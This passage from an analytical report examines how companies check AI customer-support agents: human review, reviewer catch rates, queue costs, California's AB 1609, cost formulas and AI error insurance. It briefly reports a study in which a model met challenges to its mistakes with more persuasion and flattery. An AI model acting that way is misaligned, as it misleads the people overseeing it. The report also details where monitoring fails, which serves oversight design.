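Ledgers work least well for checking what people wrote. On two rules that depended on the content of messages, such as a ban on sharing private information, the method ranked conversations correctly about 13 percentage points less often than rereading did. This matters in customer support because many errors there are false statements. If Revolut wanted to find every subscriber whom its assistant had told about a £55 downgrade fee, a ledger of actions alone would probably not mention the fee. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the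 original conversations, because every later check will miss a fact that the ledger left out.

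## How well people catch an AI agent's errors

Many of the checks described so far leave the hard cases to a person, who approves a refund, corrects a draft or takes over the conversation. But in experiments outside customer support, people often adopted wrong AI answers. Field studies of thousands of support staff who work with AI measured speed, customer ratings and repeat contacts, but none reports what share of the AI's errors the staff caught.

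### Three ways to involve a person

Suppose the agent drafts an offer of $120 for the jacket when the shop owes $60.

The shop could have an employee review every draft and send, edit or replace it. The employee would see the customer's message beside the draft, ideally with the order and the policy. This can catch any wrong reply, but the reviewing time adds up. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that an average support chat on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, had 7.24 rounds of messages and took 248 seconds of a worker's active time. With one draft per round, a reviewer who spent more than about 34 seconds on each draft would take longer than those workers took to handle the whole chat.

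The shop could instead ask for approval only when a check flags something or the sum is large. The reviewer then sees the proposed $120 refund and the reason for the flag, and looks up the order and the rule. As a rough guide to how long such steps take, Airbnb's staff needed a median of 1.3 minutes to choose between two suggested replies and 1.9 minutes to judge whether the source documents were relevant, according to Zhao and colleagues. The averages were 4.0 and 4.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. For smaller sums, reviewers can catch only the errors that the check flags. If it flags 75% of errors and reviewers recognise 80% of those, they stop 60% of errors.

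Finally, a person can take over after an escalation. They see the whole conversation, but the customer may already have read the $120 offer. They also have to stay until the conversation ends. The average Taobao chat lasted 7.7 minutes from start to finish.

### How often people accept wrong suggestions

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

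*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestion also made mistakes on those questions, but significantly fewer, so the wrong labels caused only some of the errors.

How well people catch an AI's errors can depend on what the screen shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant, on examples where the assistant had low confidence in its verdict. Seeing only the evidence the assistant had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on examples it had judged correctly. On examples it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the assistant's verdict as well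 helped people more when it was right but hurt them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers clearly raised their accuracy on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not significantly raise it on the 76 it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

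Low-confidence questions are a reasonable stand-in for a queue of flagged cases, though neither experiment involved support staff. In the jacket case, the results suggest showing the reviewer the order date and the refund rule, and asking what the shop owes, before showing the agent's proposed refund. A reviewer who has just worked out that the shop owes $60 would probably notice that the agent proposed $120.

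### Warnings, explanations and sources

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI to complete a task. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, such a warning did not significantly change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more effective, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A note that the agent often overlooks the 30-day limit might therefore help a reviewer more than a general reminder to be careful.

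Explanations sometimes made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, while source citations and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. A checker's explanation for a flag could likewise persuade a reviewer to uphold a false alarm, so a link to the order and the exact rule would be safer.

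Prompts that make people stop and think do not reliably help them catch an AI's errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people reviewing AI-written work. People missed the fewest errors with a prompt about the AI's assumptions and the most with a "what if" prompt. Only the difference between these two was significant, so neither clearly did better than no prompt.

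Asking the AI to defend its answer may make matters worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which management consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery. A reviewer who doubts the $120 should open the order instead of asking the agent whether it is sure.

### When errors are rare

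If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who approves every draft without reading it still makes the right decision 98% of the time. An ordinary day's work would not reveal that this reviewer catches no errors.

There is little direct evidence on how well people catch rare AI errors. The closest experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), gave 577 people an AI diagram-drawing tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. This fits the worry that people come to trust a tool that rarely fails, but the experiment measured how much people used the tool, not how well they caught its errors, and even its lowest error rate was far above 2%. A 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, cited in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that workers often put in less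 effort as AI tools improved.

Management attention may also matter. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding drafts with known errors to their queue, with a safeguard that keeps those drafts from reaching customers. The test needs a fair number of these drafts to give a precise result. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The company can also measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct drafts in the same queue that the reviewer wrongly flags.

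### Support staff who can ignore the AI

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 support workers for a business software company. Of these, 1,636 got an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies that only the worker could see, and the worker could send, edit or ignore them. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average.

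Workers followed 38% of the suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not record which suggestions were wrong, so we can't tell from this rate how well workers filtered out errors. Workers who ignored 62% of suggestions at random would discard 62% of both the right and the wrong ones.

Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed on average, so any bad suggestions that got through did no visible damage overall. But both measures fell slightly for the most skilled workers, yet these workers followed more suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on the AI too much, taking an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply.

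Alibaba ran a randomised experiment with a similar tool in early 2024, on 5,940 Taobao support workers with less than a year's experience. Ni and colleagues report that on an average day, a worker with access sent suggestions unedited in 21.9% of chats and edited them in 7.0%. Over the four weeks, unedited use grew and editing stayed about the same. Workers may have been learning to trust good suggestions, or they may have been reading suggestions less closely. The data don't show which, because nobody marked the suggestions as right or wrong.

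With the tool, workers identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster and got slightly better ratings. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Ni and colleagues link this to disrupted work habits, since these workers spent more time away from each chat and answered more slowly. The decline is therefore not clear evidence that they missed errors.

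Airbnb's project is more relevant here because its staff judged the AI's output. Forty employees handled more than 5,000 cases through a messaging channel where customers expect an answer within hours. For each case, they compared two suggested replies, recorded whether they would use one and why, rated the source documents, and noted any missing information. After Airbnb retrained its models on these judgements, the share of correct responses rose from 85.1% to 88.2%, or about a fifth fewer errors. Retraining instead on judgements collected outside live work raised the share to 86.8%.

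Staff corrections can therefore prevent later errors as well as stop the one at hand. But the judgements that Zhao and colleagues collected were imperfect. In checks by expert reviewers and an LLM judge, the recorded decision about using a suggestion was consistent with the reply sent in about 78% of cases. In one type of conflict, an employee rejected a suggestion for its formatting and then sent a reply formatted the same way.

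When employees noted missing information during the case, reviewers agreed with them 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% when employees noted it afterwards. Their other judgements were about as good at either time, so employees could leave those until the customer had an answer.

### Taking over from the agent

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that talked to Taobao customers directly. Of 647 workers, 302 supervised the agent on standard requests while handling other chats themselves, and the rest handled all their chats without it. A monitoring program escalated a chat when the request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative.

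The agent started 11,069 chats, and a person eventually took over in 65% of them. Wang and colleagues matched each of these chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the beginning.

| Who or what triggered the takeover | Share of chats | Length of chat | Rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contact within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program: request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
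| Program: frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (*p* < 0.1) |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |

Workers recovered well when the agent had only reached its limits, but did badly with customers who were already frustrated. In the chat logs, workers replied more slowly to these customers, wrote fewer messages, and did less to gather information or offer solutions, which may partly explain the poor results. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little hope of rescuing the conversation, and that earlier takeovers would have gone better. The supervisors' own interventions, which came earlier, support this. But supervisors chose when to step in and may have picked chats that were easier to save.

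The study did not count false statements by the agent. Chats without a takeover led to no extra repeat contacts, which is mildly reassuring, but a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to write again. Supervisors also had other work and averaged about three open chats at once, so they could not have read every message the agent sent.

### How false alarms lengthen the queue

If a company has 10,000 conversations a day and a check flags 6% of them, its reviewers have 600 to read. At four minutes each, that takes 40 hours. Four reviewers would be busy for all of a ten-hour day, and the queue would grow whenever flags arrived a little faster than average, so the company would employ five.

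A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait *W* before a review starts. It assumes that flags arrive at random and that review times vary. Let *s* be the average review time, *c* the number of reviewers, and *a* the average number of reviewers the work keeps busy, here 4:

$$W = P_{\text{wait}}\cdot\frac{s}{c-a}, \qquad P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

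*P*<sub>wait</sub> is the chance that all reviewers are busy when a flag arrives. With five reviewers, it is 55%, and the average wait is 2.2 minutes. The wait and the review together delay the customer's reply by about six minutes.

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 conversations contain an error and that the check flags 150 of them. The other 450 flags are false alarms, which is 4.6% of the 9,800 conversations without errors. If that rate doubles, perhaps because a new policy makes the checker less accurate, there are 900 false alarms and 1,050 reviews. Review time grows from 40 hours to 70, but the check still catches only 150 errors.

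| Reviewers | 600 reviews a day | 1,050 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Average wait 2.2 minutes | Queue grows all day, and the last case waits 4 hours |
| 6 | Average wait 0.6 minutes | Queue grows all day, and the last case waits 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 8 | Average wait 4 seconds | Average wait 2.5 minutes |

Five reviewers can finish 75 cases an hour, but 105 now arrive, so the queue grows by 30 an hour. After 38 minutes, a newly flagged conversation has to wait 15 minutes. To keep up without more staff, the reviewers would have to finish each case in less than 2.9 minutes. False alarms now make up 86% of the flags, up from 75%, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right more often than before. Whether eight reviewers are worth paying for depends on what the 150 caught errors would have cost.

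Flags also arrive less evenly in real queues than in this one. Many may arrive at once when a delivery service fails or a price changes, which is when the agent's information is most likely to be out of date.

### California's 15-minute rule

From 1 January 2027, a California law will limit how long some companies can make customers wait for a person. The governor signed the law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California.

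During regular business hours, these businesses must let customers ask for a person on every platform where they offer customer service, including chatbots and telephone lines. They must then make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to set a specific time within one business day when a person will contact them. Once a customer has reached a person, the business must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait, including escalation queues, under an hour.

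The law has large gaps. The 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail, so it would not have applied to the emails that Cursor's users sent to "Sam". The law also excludes services with a free option, so it probably would not have helped Daniel Fisk Bennett, who was trying to reach a person at Meta about a Facebook page. Other exemptions include hospitals' healthcare communications, credit reporting agencies and emergencies.

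Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business acts in good faith if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, so a single long wait would not necessarily break the law.

Lawmakers loosened the time limits as they revised the bill. GovTech reports that the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, first proposed five minutes, while lobbyists at one point asked for an hour. In an earlier version, the alternative was an appointment within one hour rather than one business day, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In a letter opposing the bill, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that rigid limits could push employees to work too fast to be careful. The final version's appointment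 option reduces that pressure, but staff who must clear a queue quickly may still check less carefully.

The time limit starts when the customer asks for a person, not when a check raises a flag. An employee who approves the agent's drafts out of the customer's sight would probably not count as a connection. But the same employees may both review flags and talk to customers, so if they are busy with 900 false alarms, customers who ask for a person have to wait too. A large company that plans to escalate whenever its check is unsure therefore needs enough staff for its busiest hours or a working appointment system.

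## When the damage prevented exceeds the cost of checking

A check saves a company money when the errors it stops would have cost more than running the check and handling everything it flags. In the illustrative example below, checking every conversation breaks even if an average error costs $25. If the agent makes a tenth as many errors, an average error must cost about $199 for checking to break even. Checking everything is therefore harder to justify with better agents, but there is still a case for checking expensive actions.

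### The value of a check per conversation

Let *e* be the share of conversations in which the agent makes an error, and *L* the average loss from an error. The check has a catch rate *r* and a false alarm rate *f*, and costs *c* to run on one conversation. Escalating a conversation to a person costs *h*.

Without a check, errors cost the company *eL* per conversation on average. With a check, it still loses *e*(1 − *r*)*L* to misses. It also pays *erh* to escalate the errors it catches, (1 − *e*)*fh* to escalate false alarms, and *c* to run the check. The net value of the check is the difference:

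$$V = eL - \big[e(1-r)L + erh + (1-e)fh + c\big] = er(L-h) - (1-e)fh - c$$

This assumes that the company escalates every flagged conversation and that a person then resolves it correctly. Setting *V* to zero gives the break-even loss per error:

$$L^{*} = h + \frac{(1-e)fh + c}{er}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 conversations with made-up but plausible values: *r* = 80%, *f* = 5%, *h* = $6 and *c* = $0.01.

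| | Agent errs in 2% of conversations | Agent errs in 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 1,600 | 160 |
| False alarms | 4,900 | 4,990 |
| Cost of escalations | $39,000 | $30,900 |
| Cost of running the check | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total cost | $40,000 | $31,900 |
| Break-even loss per error | $25 | $199 |

In the first column, the company spends $29,400 of the $40,000 on conversations in which the agent made no errors. With the better agent, it pays about 80% as much but catches a tenth as many errors.

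The false alarm rate in the formula is for a whole conversation. A check that wrongly flags 1% of correct drafts will flag about 7% of conversations with seven correct drafts, if the false alarms are independent.

If reviewers recognise only 80% of the errors the check sends them, the check prevents 1,280 errors instead of 1,600, and the break-even loss rises from $25 to about $31.

### Putting published figures into the formula

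**Cost of running the check.** Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (February 2026) lists a basic prompt to a language model at 2 credits, a standard one at 4 and an advanced one at 16. *Agentforce Pricing* lists 100,000 credits at $500, so these prompts cost 1, 2 and 8 cents respectively. Checking seven drafts with the advanced prompt would cost 56 cents per conversation. Costs in the experiments described earlier had a similar range, from about 1 cent per conversation for PolicyGuard to between 34 and 56 cents for PolicyGuide.

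In tests by Ta and colleagues, a reviewer that read nearly every response raised the average length of a simulated support conversation from 159 to 384 seconds. This added between five and six seconds to each of about 40 turns. The slowest 5% of conversations took more than 16 minutes, up from about 8. PolicyGuard added only 13 seconds per conversation.

A delay of a few seconds for checking matters little in an email, but it could double the wait in a chat. One way to price the delay is to count the customers who give up and ask for a person. At $6 per human contact, one extra request in every 600 conversations costs as much as running a one-cent check on all 600.

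**A human contact.** Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that by 2030 an AI resolution will cost more than $3, which it says is more than many offshore human agents cost. This suggests that *h* could be below $3 for a company with offshore staff. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, which is investor research, estimates that a human resolution costs roughly $10 to $15 but gives no method. The example's $6 lies between these figures.

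The cost also depends on what the person has to do. At an assumed $30 per hour, including overheads, $6 pays for 12 minutes, which in many cases is enough time to take over a chat. Approving or rejecting a draft in four minutes would cost $2. Gartner also expects rules on access to human staff to increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. It says companies may have to rehire at higher salaries, which would raise *h*.

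**The agent's error rate.** Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy* puts hallucination rates at under 1% for advanced support systems and 2% to 5% for standard ones that retrieve documents. Fin is a vendor and doesn't explain how it measured these rates. The same guide says leading agents answer 95% to 99% of questions correctly, so 1% to 5% of their answers could be wrong even if they rarely invent anything. This range is closer to *e*, which includes every kind of error. The guide suggests auditing at least 200 responses, but 200 is too few to confirm a rate below 1%.

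The next table changes the 2% example one line at a time.

| Change | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|
| None | $25 |
| Agent errs in 10.5% of conversations, as in Wu and colleagues' live audit | $9 |
| Agent errs in 1% | $44 |
| A person only approves or rejects a draft (*h* = $2) | $9 |
| A human contact costs $15 | $62 |
| Running the check costs 56 cents | $59 |
| Catch rate 83% and false alarm rate 19%, as in T-Tech's corrected results | $74 |

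The example's 5% false alarm rate is well below what most tests on written replies have found. If T-Tech's rates for single answers also applied to whole conversations, the break-even loss would be almost $700 for an agent that errs in only 0.2% of conversations. Few companies could justify escalating every flag from such a check.

### How the price of the agent affects the calculation

Many companies pay for their agent by result. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent* lists a price of $0.99 per outcome, charged at most once per conversation, with no charge when Fin simply passes the customer to the company's staff. An escalation therefore saves the company $0.99, which reduces the net cost of a $6 human contact to $5.01 and the break-even loss in the example from $25 to $21. Salesforce also offers a price of $2 per conversation, which may not fall when a person has to finish the work.

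Pricing by outcome gives the vendor a reason to escalate less, because every false alarm costs it a fee. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for more help after Fin's last answer. If a customer believes a false answer and leaves, the conversation would count as resolved, so the company could pay 99 cents for an error. Vendors also have a reputation to protect, but a buyer should still measure errors itself and help decide how readily the check escalates.

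The cost of checking is small compared with what automation can save. Without checking, an agent that resolved all 100,000 conversations at 99 cents each instead of $6 would save the company $501,000. Checking would cost about $34,000, or 7% of those savings. A company could reasonably accept that price even without a precise estimate of *L*, especially in the first months, when it doesn't yet know how often its agent is wrong.

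### What an error costs

*L* is the hardest number to estimate. It includes money paid by mistake, staff time spent on complaints, compensation, and profit lost when customers leave. In the jacket case, a $120 refund costs the shop $60, because it owed the other $60 anyway. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 for one wrong answer, but most wrong answers don't end in a tribunal. If one in a hundred did, and each cost that much, they would add about C$8 to the average cost of an error.

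Some errors make the company money. If the agent refuses the jacket refund, the shop keeps $60 unless the customer complains. A Revolut subscriber who believed in the £55 downgrade fee might have kept paying for the plan. If a company counts only its own losses, these errors have a low or negative *L*, and checking for them would not seem worthwhile under the formula. To avoid this, the company can count money wrongly kept from a customer as a loss of the same size. This also gives some weight to the risk of later claims and penalties.

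The loss from customers who leave is harder to estimate. If a customer would bring in $200 of future profit and a wrong answer raises the chance of losing her by five percentage points, that adds $10 to *L*. The increase has to be relative to her chance of leaving after a correct answer, since some customers leave anyway.

Surveys rarely supply that number. destinationCRM's *GenAI to Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents* mentions research on AI customer service failures from Qualtrics, which sells customer survey software. A general failure rate includes customers who got no answer or couldn't reach a person, and checking for false statements would not have helped them. A company can get a better estimate from its own records. It can compare how often customers leave after a wrong reply found in a random audit with how often they leave after a correct reply to a similar question.

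The very large figures in articles about AI liability come from other kinds of cases, so they don't help estimate the cost of a misquoted refund rule. Ross (2026), writing for S&P Global, cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books and a fraud in Hong Kong in which a deepfake video call led an employee to transfer about $25 million. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. The categories it lists are patents, copyright, and claims about privacy and misuse of personal data.

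### Letting the agent correct its own draft

Escalation is the largest cost in the example, so a company can save a lot by first sending a flagged draft back to the agent. Suppose a rewrite and a second check cost *w*. A share *u* of flagged conversations still goes to a person, a share *k* of the flagged errors survives the rewrite and reaches the customer, and the rewrite introduces an error into a share *b* of the drafts that were correct. The net value becomes

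$$V = er\big[(1-k)L - uh\big] - (1-e)f\,(uh + bL) - \big[er + (1-e)f\big]w - c$$

Intercom's experiment with 148 known hallucinations gives *u* = 19% and *k* = 6%. The experiment included no correct drafts, so the example assumes that 19% of the false alarms also end up with a person, and that *w* is 2 cents.

With these values and an agent that errs in 2% of conversations, escalations fall from 6,500 to 1,235 and the total cost falls from $40,000 to about $8,500. The check now prevents 1,504 errors instead of 1,600, and the break-even loss falls from $25 to about $5.70, which is less than the cost of a single escalation because the agent corrects most errors without a person.

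This estimate sets *b* to zero. If rewriting introduces an error into 4% of the falsely flagged drafts, it creates 196 new errors, and the break-even loss rises only to about $6.50. But for an agent that errs in 0.2% of conversations, the same 4% would mean that the check prevents about 150 errors and creates about 200. If new errors cost as much as the old ones, the check would then do more harm than good, whatever the cost of an error. A company with an accurate agent therefore needs to know how often its rewrites introduce errors into correct drafts. One precaution is to compare the two versions and keep the original if the rewrite changes a price, date or condition that the checker had not flagged.

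### Checking only expensive actions

The formula uses an average loss, which can hide large differences between actions. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations lead to a refund, every flag goes to a person, and the other values are the same as in the first example.

| Size of refund | Number | Average loss per error | Net value of checking, 2% errors | Net value, 0.2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
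| Up to $50 | 7,000 | $15 | −$1,120 | −$2,065 |
| $50 to $200 | 2,500 | $80 | +$2,200 | −$478 |
| Over $200 | 500 | $300 | +$2,200 | +$81 |

The average loss across all refunds is $45.50. At an error rate of 2%, this exceeds the $25 break-even point, and checking every refund gains the company $3,280. Checking only refunds above $50 gains $4,400, because the company no longer pays people to look into false alarms about small sums. At an error rate of 0.2%, checking every refund would lose the company about $2,460, and only the 500 largest are worth checking.

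A fixed rule can check the amount at almost no cost and send only the larger refunds to an LLM judge or a person. The rule should also account for the likely loss. A $150 refund outside the policy may lose more money than a routine $500 refund on a cancelled order, because the entire $150 may be a mistake.

A limit on the refund amount misses wrongful refusals, since an agent that refuses a refund proposes no payment. It also misses damaging actions that move no money, such as changing the email address on an account, which could let a thief take it over. Companies can list such actions and check them all.

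The third gap is that an agent can make several small payments instead of one large one, either by mistake or because a customer has worked out the limit. The rules in Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme cap each payment and also limit the number of actions and their total value. A shop that checks single refunds above $50 could also check any refund that brings a customer's total for the month above $100.

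### Losses that are rare but very large

If 1,999 of the 2,000 errors in the first example cost $10 each and the last one sends $50,000 to the wrong person, the average loss is $35, so the check is worth its cost. But if such a payment happens once per 100,000 conversations on average, a given 100,000 conversations have a 37% chance of including none. A company that estimated *L* from those conversations would get $10 and drop the check.

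Collecting more data narrows the estimate slowly. After 100,000 conversations without a $50,000 error, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below about three in 100,000. Three such errors would add $75 to the average loss, so the records are consistent with an *L* anywhere from $10 to $85. The company would do better to check what the agent is able to do. If the payment system refuses anything above $1,000, the agent cannot lose $50,000 in one payment, whatever its error rate.

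Checking every conversation is also an expensive way to prevent one large mistake. If only 500 of the 100,000 conversations involve a payment that could cause such a loss, a person can review them all for $3,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors would prevent $40,000 in losses on average. Checking every conversation would prevent the same average loss if it also caught 80% of them, but it would cost $40,000.

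Many small losses can also add up to a large one. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods, causing thousands of identical claims. In customer support, an outdated fee in a help article could produce the same wrong answer for every customer who asks. The 80% catch rate is then misleading, because the check may flag all of those answers or none.

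But catching the first such answer can be worth far more than one *L*. If the person who handles it corrects the help article, the company also avoids all the later errors. The formula leaves out this benefit, which depends on someone looking for the cause of each caught error, not just fixing the reply.

### What insurers cover in 2026

An insurance premium would be useful outside evidence on the cost of errors, because an insurer that underestimates losses has to pay for them. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the lack of past claims makes losses caused by AI hard to price. Testudo, a startup with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, says it can quote a price for generative AI cover within an hour, but the article gives no example of a price.

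Most older policies do not mention AI, so they may cover its errors by default. Lyons explains that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", and that insurers are starting to address AI explicitly. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A misquoted fare or a mistaken refund would not normally count as any of these, so the new exclusions change little for the errors discussed here.

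Errors and omissions insurance is more relevant because it covers financial losses caused by mistakes in a company's services. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this type of policy. The exclusion applies to content and communications that a company creates or sends using AI, which includes an AI support agent's replies.

Cyber insurance may not cover the remaining losses. These policies usually require a security event, such as an intrusion, and Claims Journal points out that an agent can cause a loss while using access the company deliberately gave it. A support agent that pays a wrong refund causes this kind of loss. Most cyber insurers are clarifying their policy wording rather than adding exclusions, although some are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

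The number of companies that have lost cover is uncertain. In July, Verisk, the parent company of ISO, did not know how many insurers were adopting its exclusions. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, and state regulators had approved no product to replace the cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies.

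Several insurers sell separate policies for AI errors, but they cover different things. *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses* (Musselwhite, 2026) describes a product that restores the cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that some general policies exclude. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover hallucinations and underperforming models.

Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a republished Financial Times article, says that a single mistake does not trigger a payment under Armilla's policy. The policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. Because the insurance protects against an unexpected rise in *e*, a company whose agent errs in a steady 2% of conversations would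 bear those losses itself, and the formula still applies to them.

The same article quotes a broker who said a general technology policy with a $5 million limit might pay at most $25,000 for AI-related losses. In the first example, $25,000 would cover 1,000 errors at the break-even loss of $25 each, or half the errors the agent makes in 100,000 conversations.

Full insurance would also give a company less reason to check its agents, since the insurer would bear the losses. Some insurers therefore look at a company's controls first. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained insurance after 5,835 tests, and that companies could now insure against an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The certificate behind the policy requires safeguards against known kinds of failure. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports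 that Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. Neither announcement gives a premium or a discount for having a check, so we can't tell from them how much insurers think a check is worth.

### Verifiable agent insurance

In October 2026, Hua and colleagues proposed a scheme in which an agent's provider pays automatically when the agent breaks a promise. They point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, so a customer may recover much less than it lost.

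Suppose a vendor promises a shop that its agent will never refund more than $500 without recorded approval. The vendor writes the promise as a program, sets a payout and deposits money in an account. Software on a blockchain, a shared public record that neither side can alter, controls the account. While the agent works, the system logs its tool calls and sends the shop a signed digital fingerprint of the log after each entry. If the shop finds a forbidden refund, it files a claim and posts a bond. An independent verifier confirms that the log matches the fingerprints and runs the program on it. If the agent broke the promise, the shop gets the payout and its bond back. Otherwise, the vendor keeps the bond. The vendor loses the claim if it doesn't produce the log within three days.

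When the researchers tested such programs on three benchmarks, the programs detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, but most of that success came from a test of attacks on agents. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, they detected violations in only 16% of the runs with violations for one model and 19% for the other. Much of the evidence they lacked, such as the customer's consent, appeared only in ordinary conversation. When the agent recorded consent and similar facts in a fixed format, detection rose to 63% and 58%. The programs raised one false alarm in 53 compliant runs.

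Recording costs less than one cent per session and adds under 80 milliseconds to each tool call. The payouts are the main expense, and Hua and colleagues did not work out how to set them. With the improved records, the programs found violations in 77 of 164 conversations by one of the two small models tested. At $50 per violation, the vendor would owe an average of about $23 per conversation if the shop claimed every time. A vendor that earns 99 cents per conversation could afford a $50 payout only if fewer than 2% of conversations led to a successful claim.

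The payout a vendor is willing to offer would therefore give a buyer evidence of how often the vendor expects its agent to break the promise. That evidence would be weak if the deposit were small, because the vendor cannot lose more than it has deposited. Hua and colleagues also warn that a dishonest vendor could provoke violations in its own sessions and claim the deposit before its customers do. The scheme covers only promises that a program can verify from the record, such as a refund limit. If a vendor promised that every reply would be accurate, a person or a language model would still have to judge whether it had kept that promise.
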